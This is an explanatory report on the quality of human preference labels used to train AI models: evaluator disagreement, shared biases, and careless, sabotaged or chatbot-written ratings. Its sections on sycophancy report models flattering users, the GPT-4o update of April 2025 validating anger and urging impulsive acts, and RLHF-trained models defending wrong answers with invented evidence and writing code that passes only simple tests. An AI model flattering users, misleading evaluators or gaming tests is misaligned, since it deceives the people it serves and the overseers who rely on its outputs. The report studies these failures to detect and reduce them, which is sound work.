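A developer can narrow down the cause of a dispute in four steps. The cheap ones come first.

**Repeat the item.** Show it again to the same people after a week or two. If they switch sides, the dispute probably comes from slips or non-attitudes. If everyone sticks to their first choice, the difference is settled. For two-way choices with random slips, a simple formula separates the two:

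2A_settled − 1 = (2A_between − 1) / (2A_self − 1)

Suppose evaluators agree with each other 70% of the time and with their own earlier labels 82% of the time. If nobody slipped, they would agree with each other about 81% of the time. Slips therefore account for 11 of the 30 percentage points of disagreement, and settled differences for the other 19. This estimate assumes that everyone slips equally often on every item.

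A developer can clarify the question by adding the missing definition or context, then give the item to new evaluators. *Athena* (2024) reports that three people who judged an AI agent's behaviour reached a kappa of 0.76 on safety but only 0.44 on helpfulness, and attributes the lower agreement to the lack of a shared definition of helpfulness. If that is right, a definition should close much of the gap. If people wanted different things from the agent, they will either keep disagreeing or follow a definition they don't believe in, so the developer should also ask evaluators whether they accept the definition.

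Asking evaluators for their reasons can show whether they disagree because they are judging different qualities. One may write that an answer contains a false claim, and another that it is friendlier. The developer can then ask about accuracy and tone separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) did this with helpfulness and safety. Crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when one choice covered both, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged each alone. Someone still has to decide which quality matters more, but that decision is now made explicitly rather than left to each evaluator.

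**Comparing groups.** If a dispute remains after the first three steps, the developer should check whether people on each side differ in profession, religion, politics or experience of the subject. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict. The developer should choose the groups in advance, because testing 20 unrelated traits at the usual 5% threshold will produce, on average, one apparent difference by chance. A dispute with no group pattern may still be real, since people in the same group can have different tastes.

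Suppose ten evaluators split six to four over whether the brisk or the reassuring answer about the tick is better. A week later, nine of them make the same choice again, so careless mistakes explain little of the split. After reading a clearer guide, one person in the minority switches sides, but the other three all write that a frightened user needs calming first. More training would then only teach them to hide a preference that many users may share.

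### When agreement becomes the goal

Agreement is easy to calculate, and reviewers and customers expect it to be high. Several of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said they aimed for high agreement even when they doubted it was the best sign of quality. One described a gap between what is publishable and "what we actually all should be doing".

Raising agreement can make the data worse. Another interviewee was on a team that labelled gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The team had trouble agreeing on how to divide up the exchanges, so it labelled longer stretches of text, partly to improve agreement. As a result, a remark that a lawyer repeated three times counted once, even though repetition can affect a jury. In preference data, a developer could similarly raise agreement by dropping pairs of answers that are close in quality or telling all evaluators to choose the shorter answer.

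Fixed thresholds penalise some subjects more than others. Lv and colleagues send any batch with a kappa below 0.4 for review. Their average for the arts is 0.348, so a typical arts batch would fail even if the experts had done nothing wrong. A review does little harm if the reviewer knows this. But Harvey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which managers treated widespread disagreement as error and rejected large numbers of people's work without paying them. If the task was ambiguous, the evaluators lost wages because of the managers' mistake, and the next group would face the same unclear question.

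Discussion can raise agreement. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. People may change their choices because a colleague points out a false claim, or because they defer to the most confident person. Recording each person's choice and reason before the discussion would help distinguish between these causes.

### Should a project leave out the person who disagrees?

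Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, faced this choice on a small scale. They wanted human judgments to test AI judges against, not to train a model, and six colleagues volunteered to compare 120 pairs of answers. One volunteer agreed with the other five less than those five agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), so the researchers left that person out. The alpha for the remaining five was 0.47.

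Excluding an evaluator who agrees less with the others can be reasonable, because someone who misunderstood the task or rushed through it will tend to agree less with everyone, and keeping their labels makes the human standard noisier. Casu and colleagues disclosed the exclusion and checked whether it changed the results. On pairs where both the AI judge and the human chose one option over the other, the same judge ranked first with either five or all six evaluators, although the order changed in the middle of the ranking.

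Conflicting labels can also harm training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn surface features such as formatting. One of its remedies was to state which preference each pair expressed, which explains a conflict without removing any evaluators.

The first argument against exclusion is that the gap may be due to chance. Over 120 pairs, the margin of error on one person's agreement rate is perhaps six to nine points, and someone always comes last among six people. Removing that person makes the panel look more reliable whether or not their judgments are worse. Here it raised average agreement from about 0.54 to 0.56.

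The sixth volunteer may also have disagreed for a good reason. In 63% of the disagreements among the remaining five, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68. So the excluded person may have had a different idea of when two answers are equally good. Casu and colleagues did not ask for reasons because they felt that explaining every pair in writing was too much to expect of unpaid volunteers, but they acknowledge that reasons would have shown what each person counted as a tie.

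On questions of value, the same rule of removing evaluators with low agreement can erase a minority view. Suppose seven of ten evaluators always put frankness first and three always put tact first. On pairs where the two conflict, each evaluator in the majority agrees with six of the other nine (67%), and each in the minority agrees with two (22%). A 50% cutoff removes all three in the minority. The remaining seven agree perfectly, and the reward model's training data for these pairs no longer shows that anyone prefers tact.

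There is little evidence that excluding evaluators with low agreement rates improves training. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out such evaluators did not help their reward model, and that including even low-confidence labels worked better than omitting them. However, their evaluators had already passed a test of agreement with the researchers, so the result may not apply to an unscreened group with many careless evaluators.

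*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, deleting logically inconsistent labels but keeping differences of judgment. In its example of a difference worth keeping, two evaluators agree on which answer is better, but one rates the worse answer normal and the other rates it bad. The compromise gives no guidance for the harder case, in which careful evaluators disagree about which answer is better.

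A fairer policy is to set the rule for removing evaluators before anyone sees the agreement rates, and to base it only on evidence other than dissent, such as failed check items or an unusual number of changed answers on repeated items. If low agreement is the only evidence against someone, the developer can ask that person and two colleagues to explain their choices on ten disputed pairs. An evaluator who missed obvious errors needs training or a different task, but one who gives coherent reasons should stay, and the developer should report results with and without that person's labels.

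## Finding the biases that evaluators share

Evaluators who all make the same mistake agree with one another, so measures of consistency and agreement will not expose it. To find a shared error, a developer has to compare their labels with something from outside the group, such as an expert's careful check.

### Why agreement hides shared errors

Suppose two evaluators judge whether answers are correct, and each misjudges 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, they both misjudge 4% of the answers and agree on 68%. Now suppose some false claims fool them both, so that they both misjudge 5.6%. Each is as accurate as before, but they now agree on 71%. A developer who watches only the agreement rate would think the labels had improved.

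In the second case, the correlation between their errors is 0.1. That looks harmless, but it greatly reduces the benefit of asking more people. If the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of c, then n evaluators are worth only this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With c = 0.1, 100 evaluators are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of evaluators is worth more than ten (1/c).

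A bias that all evaluators share is even worse. Suppose evaluators score answers out of ten, and all add half a point for a friendly tone. Their remaining errors are typically two points in either direction, with a correlation of 0.1 between evaluators.

| Evaluators | Independent evaluators they are worth | Typical remaining error in the average | Shared bias in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
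| 100 | 9.2 | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.63 | 0.5 |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to a workforce of 1,000 split into groups of 200. If errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups, the average of the 1,000 people's judgments is about as precise as that of 48 independent evaluators. If the same correlation applied across the whole workforce, the equivalent number would be ten. Hiring several contractors can therefore make an average more precise, but it does not remove any bias they all share.

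A developer cannot work out c from agreement alone, because two matching labels may both be right or both be wrong. The developer needs items with known correct answers.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with users when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether human labels encourage it. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that evaluators would prefer an answer, with the other features held constant. No feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest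 effects, though evaluators also rewarded truthfulness.

In a second experiment, crowd workers read 266 common misconceptions, each stated by an imaginary user, and chose between an answer that corrected the user and a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers could not look anything up, so some who chose the endorsement were probably fooled by it rather than drawn to flattery. The reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned partly from human labels, scored the endorsement higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts, which made the test severe.

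However, agreeing with a user is often the right thing to do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader on three public datasets to assess both how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| | Anthropic's early data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
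| Chosen answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of that preference was for warranted agreement, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that evaluators generally teach models to flatter. But the 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena is what we would expect if voters there did reward flattery.

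These gaps are not adjusted for other differences between the answers. The two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so if the better models are also more agreeable, some of the gap reflects their quality. Sharma and colleagues' regression handles this problem better, though it does not separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement.

Users who rate answers to their own problems have an additional reason to favour answers that agree with them. In the experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality (regression coefficient 0.375, standard error 0.093) and trusted the model more. The answers also made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship in question. A sincere thumbs-up from such a user may therefore reward an answer that harmed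 them.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training makes a model more sycophantic. Take a user with a false belief, and sort the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. As described earlier, ideal training reweights the answers by exp(r/β), where r is an answer's reward and β the weight of the penalty. Agreement becomes more common exactly when

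average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers

When the penalty is strong, this comes down to which group has the higher average reward.

Suppose a user is sure that petroleum jelly draws out a tick, and the untuned model agrees 30% of the time. Evaluators choose the agreeing answer over the correction 56% of the time, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. If all answers within each group earn the same reward, the tuned model agrees 35% of the time with β = 1 and 83% of the time with β = 0.1, so a small β can turn a slight preference among evaluators into the model's usual behaviour.

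The strength of each preference matters as well as its direction. If agreement wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds of agreement are −0.11, so the reward favours correction on average. Under a weak penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can shift the balance towards agreement.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers generated new answers and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment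 did not trace the higher scores back to human labels, so it is better evidence that selecting for reward amplifies sycophancy than that evaluators are its source.

The researchers also conjecture that evaluators who write their own prompts make models more sycophantic, because they reward answers that repeat their own misconceptions. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, and Arena has the largest gap on invalid moral claims, which is consistent with the conjecture. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet directly compared evaluators who write their own prompts with those who don't.

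Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the tick example, a penalty of 0.24 would hold agreement at 30% but not reduce it, because the method is designed only to stop training from increasing agreement. The method also needs software that can detect both a false belief and an answer that endorses it. The researchers have not yet measured how well the correction works in full training.

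### Length and layout

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined public training data in which evaluators chose between two answers. When only one answer had a list, evaluators chose it 65.5% of the time. They chose the answer with more technical jargon 54.4% of the time. These figures alone do not prove a bias, because better-organised answers may also be more accurate.

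To separate the two, the researchers used a language model to create pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list layout, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, adding the feature made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (correlation −0.12) but made reward models more likely to score it higher (+0.36). Reward models differed from the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon, but on only about 15% of those that tested list layout. So people do seem to like lists, while the reward models had learned to favor vagueness and jargon, a preference people mostly don't share.

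The researchers then added pairs to the training data in which the wordier or vaguer version was marked as worse. This cut the average disagreement between reward models and people from 39.4% to 32.5% without lowering the models' general accuracy much. A developer can use this method against any surface feature it can describe, provided it first checks that people have no good reason to want that feature.

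Experts also tend to choose longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians between AI answers to medical questions, and found that the chosen answers were systematically longer. Yet clinicians gave longer answers failing marks for harmlessness 49.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for shorter ones. This may be partly because harder cases get longer answers.

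Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety, emphasising that in 46% of the votes the chosen answer was no safer than the rejected one. But that figure includes pairs in which both answers were equally safe. Clinicians chose an answer they had rated as less safe only 4.0% of the time. In separate regressions, a group of "surface" features fitted the votes slightly better than the safety and accuracy ratings did (0.588 against 0.551 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance), but that group included clarity and completeness, which are valuable in medical advice. Because the same clinician gave both the preference and the ratings, a danger the clinician overlooked would not appear in either.

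*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes formatting, length and language together in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site where people compare chatbots. Their effects overlap heavily, and bold text and a varied vocabulary are the features most consistently correlated with winning. Whether such preferences count as bias depends on what the rating is meant to measure. Bold text doesn't make bad advice safer, but numbered steps may make advice easier to follow for someone holding tweezers in one hand and a phone in the other.

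### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to see. The researchers told language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowd workers. One group of workers scored overall quality, another marked errors and a third rated how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

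The crowd workers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with the quality score at 0.68. Part of that correlation could be because good answers deserve a confident tone, but this doesn't explain the mistaken error counts as easily. The study's main weakness is that the researchers themselves provided the expert standard used to test their hypothesis.

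Evaluators also let their general impression of an answer affect their judgment of its facts. To check that workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. Workers marked more factual errors in these answers, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. Asking about accuracy separately, as the earlier sections recommended, therefore helps less if the evaluator has already decided that the answer is bad.

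### Errors that everyone misses

Some errors escape evaluators because checking takes more time or knowledge than they have. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a recheck of 500 summaries that human annotators had judged consistent with their source texts. People reviewed possible errors suggested by an AI model and found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged AI answers over three rounds and kept treating dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible.

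Training can teach a model to exploit this weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from the same model before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to test a computer program. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct.

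| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests standing in for evaluators | | 18.3 points higher |

After training, the answers were hardly any more accurate, but people approved of them more often. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, it wrote code that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

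Time pressure probably made the results worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. People had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. However, the first reward model in the table was trained on ratings from people who had no time limit, so more time would not necessarily have kept the model from learning to persuade. The models were small even for 2024, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages from a current one. But the problem can arise at any size, because if evaluators can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, their ratings don't train the reward model to score the right one higher.

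### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a shared bias in its users when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The update reached all users on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company did not say how much each change contributed.

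Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against these favourable results and released the update.

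The trial with users could not have shown whether the model had improved or become more sycophantic, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users tend to like flattery, their approval will rise in either case. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their complaint, though vague, was more informative than one would guess from the numbers.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release "the wrong call" and announced several changes:

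- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, could block a release even when user trials looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

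The second change addresses the mistake most directly because it lets a tester's judgment outweigh a popular result. But it works only if managers are willing to delay a product that users appear to like.

### Could distress shift everyone's judgments?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that evaluators who work under prolonged stress, or who read many distressing conversations, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

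No one has completed a test of this hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and much less is known about those who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could affect preference labels if people move between the two kinds of work, or if they read accounts of abuse and self-harm in the conversations they compare.

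Even a small effect on the labels can matter. If 20% of the labels come from people in such a state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favor of that answer. That creates a reward gap of 0.12, which would multiply the odds of the supportive answer by about 3.3 in an ideal model with β = 0.1. The researchers chose the 20% and the 15 points as illustrations, and nobody has measured either.

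They make five predictions:

1. The longer evaluators have been exposed to distressing content, the more they favour unconditional validation.
2. Models trained on their labels show this style mainly in conversations about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all in neutral ones.
3. Models whose evaluators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. Affected models spend more of an answer on validation and less on practical next steps when a user is in distress.
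5. On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models are more likely to offer support and less likely to refuse.

The audit protocol uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. The auditor collects at least five answers per prompt from each model. Software then measures features such as how early the first validating sentence comes, how many hedges the answer contains and how often it recommends professional help. The auditor checks some of the software's measurements for reliability and compares the models within each group of prompts.

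The protocol can detect an emotional style but cannot show where it came from. A sensible model should sound warmer to a bereaved user than to someone asking for a train time, so the second prediction could hold even if every evaluator was calm and well rested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that companies may also train for warmth deliberately. Their planned pilot can only test the measuring method, because it compares three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, whose newly collected preference ratings came from GPT-4o rather than people.

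The first prediction is the real test of the idea, and checking it requires confidential records of what each evaluator saw and when. Even those records could mislead if evaluators who handle distressing material also get different pairs to compare. A controlled experiment would randomly assign people to read neutral or distressing material, then have everyone judge the same pairs. It would need an ethical review because it would deliberately upset some participants.

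### How to look for a shared bias

A developer can begin with pairs of answers that differ in one feature. It might take a correct answer about the tick, write a second version that is twice as long but adds no information, and do the same for many other questions. If evaluators choose the longer version in 60% of 400 independent judgments, the margin of error is about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. In a second set, the worse answer should have the feature, for example a long wrong answer paired with a short right one, to measure how much the preference reduces accuracy.

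Rewriting an answer tends to change more than the intended feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions. Because the model had rewritten both, any general polish it added would affect them about equally.

The next check is to have experts review a random sample of the labels, including items on which every evaluator agreed. A developer who sends experts only the disputed items will never find the errors that every evaluator missed. The experts should have more time and better sources than the evaluators had, and should judge each item before seeing the evaluators' labels. If they find serious errors in 20 of 200 unanimously approved answers, the estimated error rate among such answers is 10%, give or take four points. Comparing that rate for confident and cautious answers, or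 for long and short ones, shows which features make errors harder to spot. Experts can all miss the same error too, so someone should verify a few answers independently, by running the code or checking the original document.

A regression can search existing labels for biases that nobody thought to test. In Sharma and colleagues' version,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ))

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the weight that the regression estimates for the feature. If the weight for length is 0.3, the longer answer wins 57% of the time when everything else is equal. Their 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

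The regression must include accuracy, or its estimates for length and layout will partly reflect evaluators' preference for correct answers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes a fuller statistical model of Arena votes, which accounts for accuracy, style, the language model that wrote the answer and whether the answer appeared on the right. It also allows preferences to vary between users and includes the option to reject both answers. The effects of features that usually occur together are still hard to separate. Sharma and colleagues had to combine two features, agreement with beliefs the user had stated and agreement with beliefs the user had only implied, because the separate estimates were unreliable.

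Once a developer has estimated the weights, it can remove the effect of style from the results. *RSI Arena* (2026) estimates the influence of length, headers, list items and bold text, then ranks the models as if their answers did not differ in these respects. It also reports the unadjusted ranking. Publishing both is wise because the adjustment removes the benefit of useful formatting along with the appeal of decoration.

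Finally, the developer can give the same 200 pairs to every contractor and every shift. If people at one contractor choose the longer answer 62% of the time and people at another choose it 50% of the time, the difference probably comes from the people, their training or their working conditions, since the answers were identical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also recommend looking for changes in evaluators' choices during a session, after a run of distressing prompts, and around the release of a new guide or model version. The developer should compare choices on similar prompts, because a change in topic can look like a change in the evaluators.

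The comparison does not show which contractor is right. The one at 50% may be ignoring useful detail, and only the expert review can settle that. The comparison also won't reveal a bias that all the contractors share, because if they all choose the longer answer 62% of the time, their results will match.

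## Detecting careless, machine-written and sabotaged ratings

Some evaluators click at random to save time, let a chatbot choose, or deliberately pick the worse answer. Their labels look the same as honest ones in the training data, so a developer has to find these labels by testing the evaluators' work or watching how they do it.

### Dismissals on OpenAI's projects

On September 22, 2026, Cox reported in 404 Media that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI on OpenAI's projects. The report draws on interviews with three contractors and on internal documents. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught".

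Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A spokesperson told Cox that Mercor's contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that the company invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. This person either chose at random without paying attention or picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

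Anonymous accounts like these, which the documents and the letter make more credible here, can show that something happens and how people do it, but not how common it is. "Tons" out of ten thousand could mean 50 people or 1,000, and dismissals only count those who got caught. One contractor said that when colleagues post an example on Slack and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes, but people only post work that already looks suspicious. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI to do their old jobs, reports Mercor's statement that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Even several hundred dismissals would be a small share of that workforce.

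### How common is AI use?

New Scientist reported in June 2026 that people were using chatbots to do their AI training work, and called the practice "seemingly widespread". The claim, quoted in the blog post *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), is based on "multiple whistleblowers" rather than a study. In another passage, reproduced in a forum thread started by Infrapink, a worker called Alice says the practice is easy to get away with if you tell the chatbot to avoid telltale signs such as too many em dashes.

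Most estimates of how many crowd workers use language models come from tasks other than rating. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) combined keystroke records with software that recognises machine-written text, and estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise a scientific abstract. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), put the share on Prolific at about a third for the same kind of task. The share is probably lower for crowd work in general, because summarising abstracts is tedious for people and easy for chatbots.

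The best evidence on everyday use puts the figure far lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 tasks they had submitted since December 2022. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1.0% of submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years. Yet 68% of the workers had used it at least once, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of cases.

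The 1% could be too low because it leaves out other chatbots, which three quarters of the workers also used regularly. It could also be too high, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly and the count includes any uses that the researchers running a study had allowed. A separate study by Prolific found little sign of chatbots infiltrating surveys. The political scientist Sean Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in that result and has not let outside researchers test its checking software (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026).

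None of these studies measured contractors who rate chatbot answers. Their rate of AI use could be much higher than 1%, because many of them must write long explanations, which a chatbot can produce in seconds. People also use AI for tasks that don't require long explanations. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

At least one large project seems to have had a much worse problem. In 2025, Inc. magazine obtained internal documents from the data supplier Scale AI about a programme to train Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts that contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and ChatGPT-written reasoning. A former manager said that nobody verified degrees and that one team once received 800 spammers. Scale AI called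 the story inaccurate and said that its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents show what people submitted, but not how much of the spam Google trained on.

### What bad labels do to the reward

In the tick example, 90% of careful readers prefer the tweezers, which gives a score gap of 2.2. If one label in ten comes from someone clicking at random, the share falls to 86% and the gap to 1.8. If those labels all favour the petroleum jelly, the share falls to 81% and the gap to 1.45, so sabotage reduces the gap about twice as much as random clicking. One saboteur among 300 evaluators would reduce the gap only from 2.20 to 2.16, which supports the contractor's doubts. However, research on deliberately corrupted feedback has found that a small share of malicious labels can sometimes change a model's behaviour.

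Labels from a chatbot may be quite good, but they do a different kind of harm by reducing the variety of opinions. In the Prolific follow-up, the summaries that the software classed as machine-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they were much more alike. If ten evaluators consult the same chatbot, the developer pays for ten opinions and gets roughly one. Suppose people split evenly between the brisk and the reassuring answer about the tick, and a tenth of the labels come from a chatbot that always picks the reassuring one. The split becomes 55% to 45%, a reward gap of 0.2. With β = 0.1, ideal tuning would multiply the odds of the reassuring answer by more than seven.

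Raters who submit AI labels as their own are cheating, even though developers openly use AI judges. A developer that chooses its own AI judge knows which labels came from it and can test them against human ones. Undisclosed AI labels corrupt the human labels needed for that test.

### How often a flag is wrong

Contractors who review other people's work on OpenAI's projects are instructed not to use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable. Scale AI's supervisors, in contrast, were advised to check entries with a detector called ZeroGPT.

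Even a fairly accurate test can wrongly flag many honest evaluators. Suppose a test flags 90% of cheats and 5% of honest evaluators. If 100 of 1,000 evaluators cheat, it flags 90 cheats and 45 honest evaluators, so one flag in three is wrong. That proportion depends heavily on how many evaluators cheat.

| Share who cheat | Cheats flagged per 1,000 people | Honest people flagged | Flags that are wrong |
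|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 85% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 11% |

The first row matches the rate that Sehgal and colleagues found for submissions. Testing every item separately would falsely flag even more honest workers, since someone with a 5% chance of a false flag on each item has a 99% chance of at least one in 100 items.

A developer can reduce false accusations by requiring flags from two different tests. If the tests err independently, both will flag 81 of the 100 cheats but only about two of the 900 honest people. Two tests of writing style are not independent, because a person who naturally writes like a chatbot will fail both. A failed style test combined with failed check items is much stronger evidence than two failed style tests.

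Looking at a person's whole record also helps if a few people do most of the cheating. Removing the 5% of workers who used ChatGPT most often would have lowered the rate in Sehgal and colleagues' data from 1.0% to 0.4%. But the researchers identified those workers afterwards, from private chat histories that an employer would not have.

### Check items

A check item has a known right answer, and the evaluator should not be able to tell it from ordinary work. A choice between removing a tick with tweezers and with petroleum jelly would make a good one. If each evaluator must answer at least 16 of 20 two-way check items correctly, someone who clicks at random will pass less than 1% of the time.

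People who click at random only some of the time are harder to catch. An evaluator who judges half the items carefully, with 95% accuracy, and guesses on the rest still passes 32% of the time. Someone who asks a chatbot will usually pass, because chatbots are good at easy factual questions. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* quotes a 2023 account of a Kenyan annotator who had ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria and said this earned him high marks for quality. To catch chatbot use, a developer could add pairs that people judge correctly but popular chatbots get wrong, though it would have to replace them as chatbots improve. A saboteur can also pass by answering the obvious items correctly, then deliberately misjudge others.

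The cutoff also fails some honest people. An evaluator who gets 85% of such items right fails 17% of the time. As in an entry test, the answer key should cover only facts, so that nobody fails for holding a minority view.

### Timing and monitoring

Timing checks catch people who submit a judgment before anyone could have read the answers. They miss people who leave the page open while doing something else, and they may miss many chatbot users. On Prolific, submissions written with AI help tended to take longer than others, perhaps partly because people ask for help on longer tasks. Timing checks can also wrongly flag fast readers, specialists who spot an error in the first line, and people hurrying to meet the employer's time limit.

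Keyboard records can be more informative when the task involves writing. In the first Prolific study, Veselovsky and colleagues' software classed 55% of summaries as machine-written when the worker had copied text, compared with 9% when the worker had not. In the second, asking workers directly not to use language models and showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. But blocking copy and paste also removes a useful clue to machine writing, and workers told directly not to use a model left more essential keywords out of the summaries they wrote themselves.

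Asking workers afterwards whether they used a language model is not a reliable substitute for checking timing and pasted text. Strict checks of both identified 31 workers as having used one, but only 11 of them admitted it.

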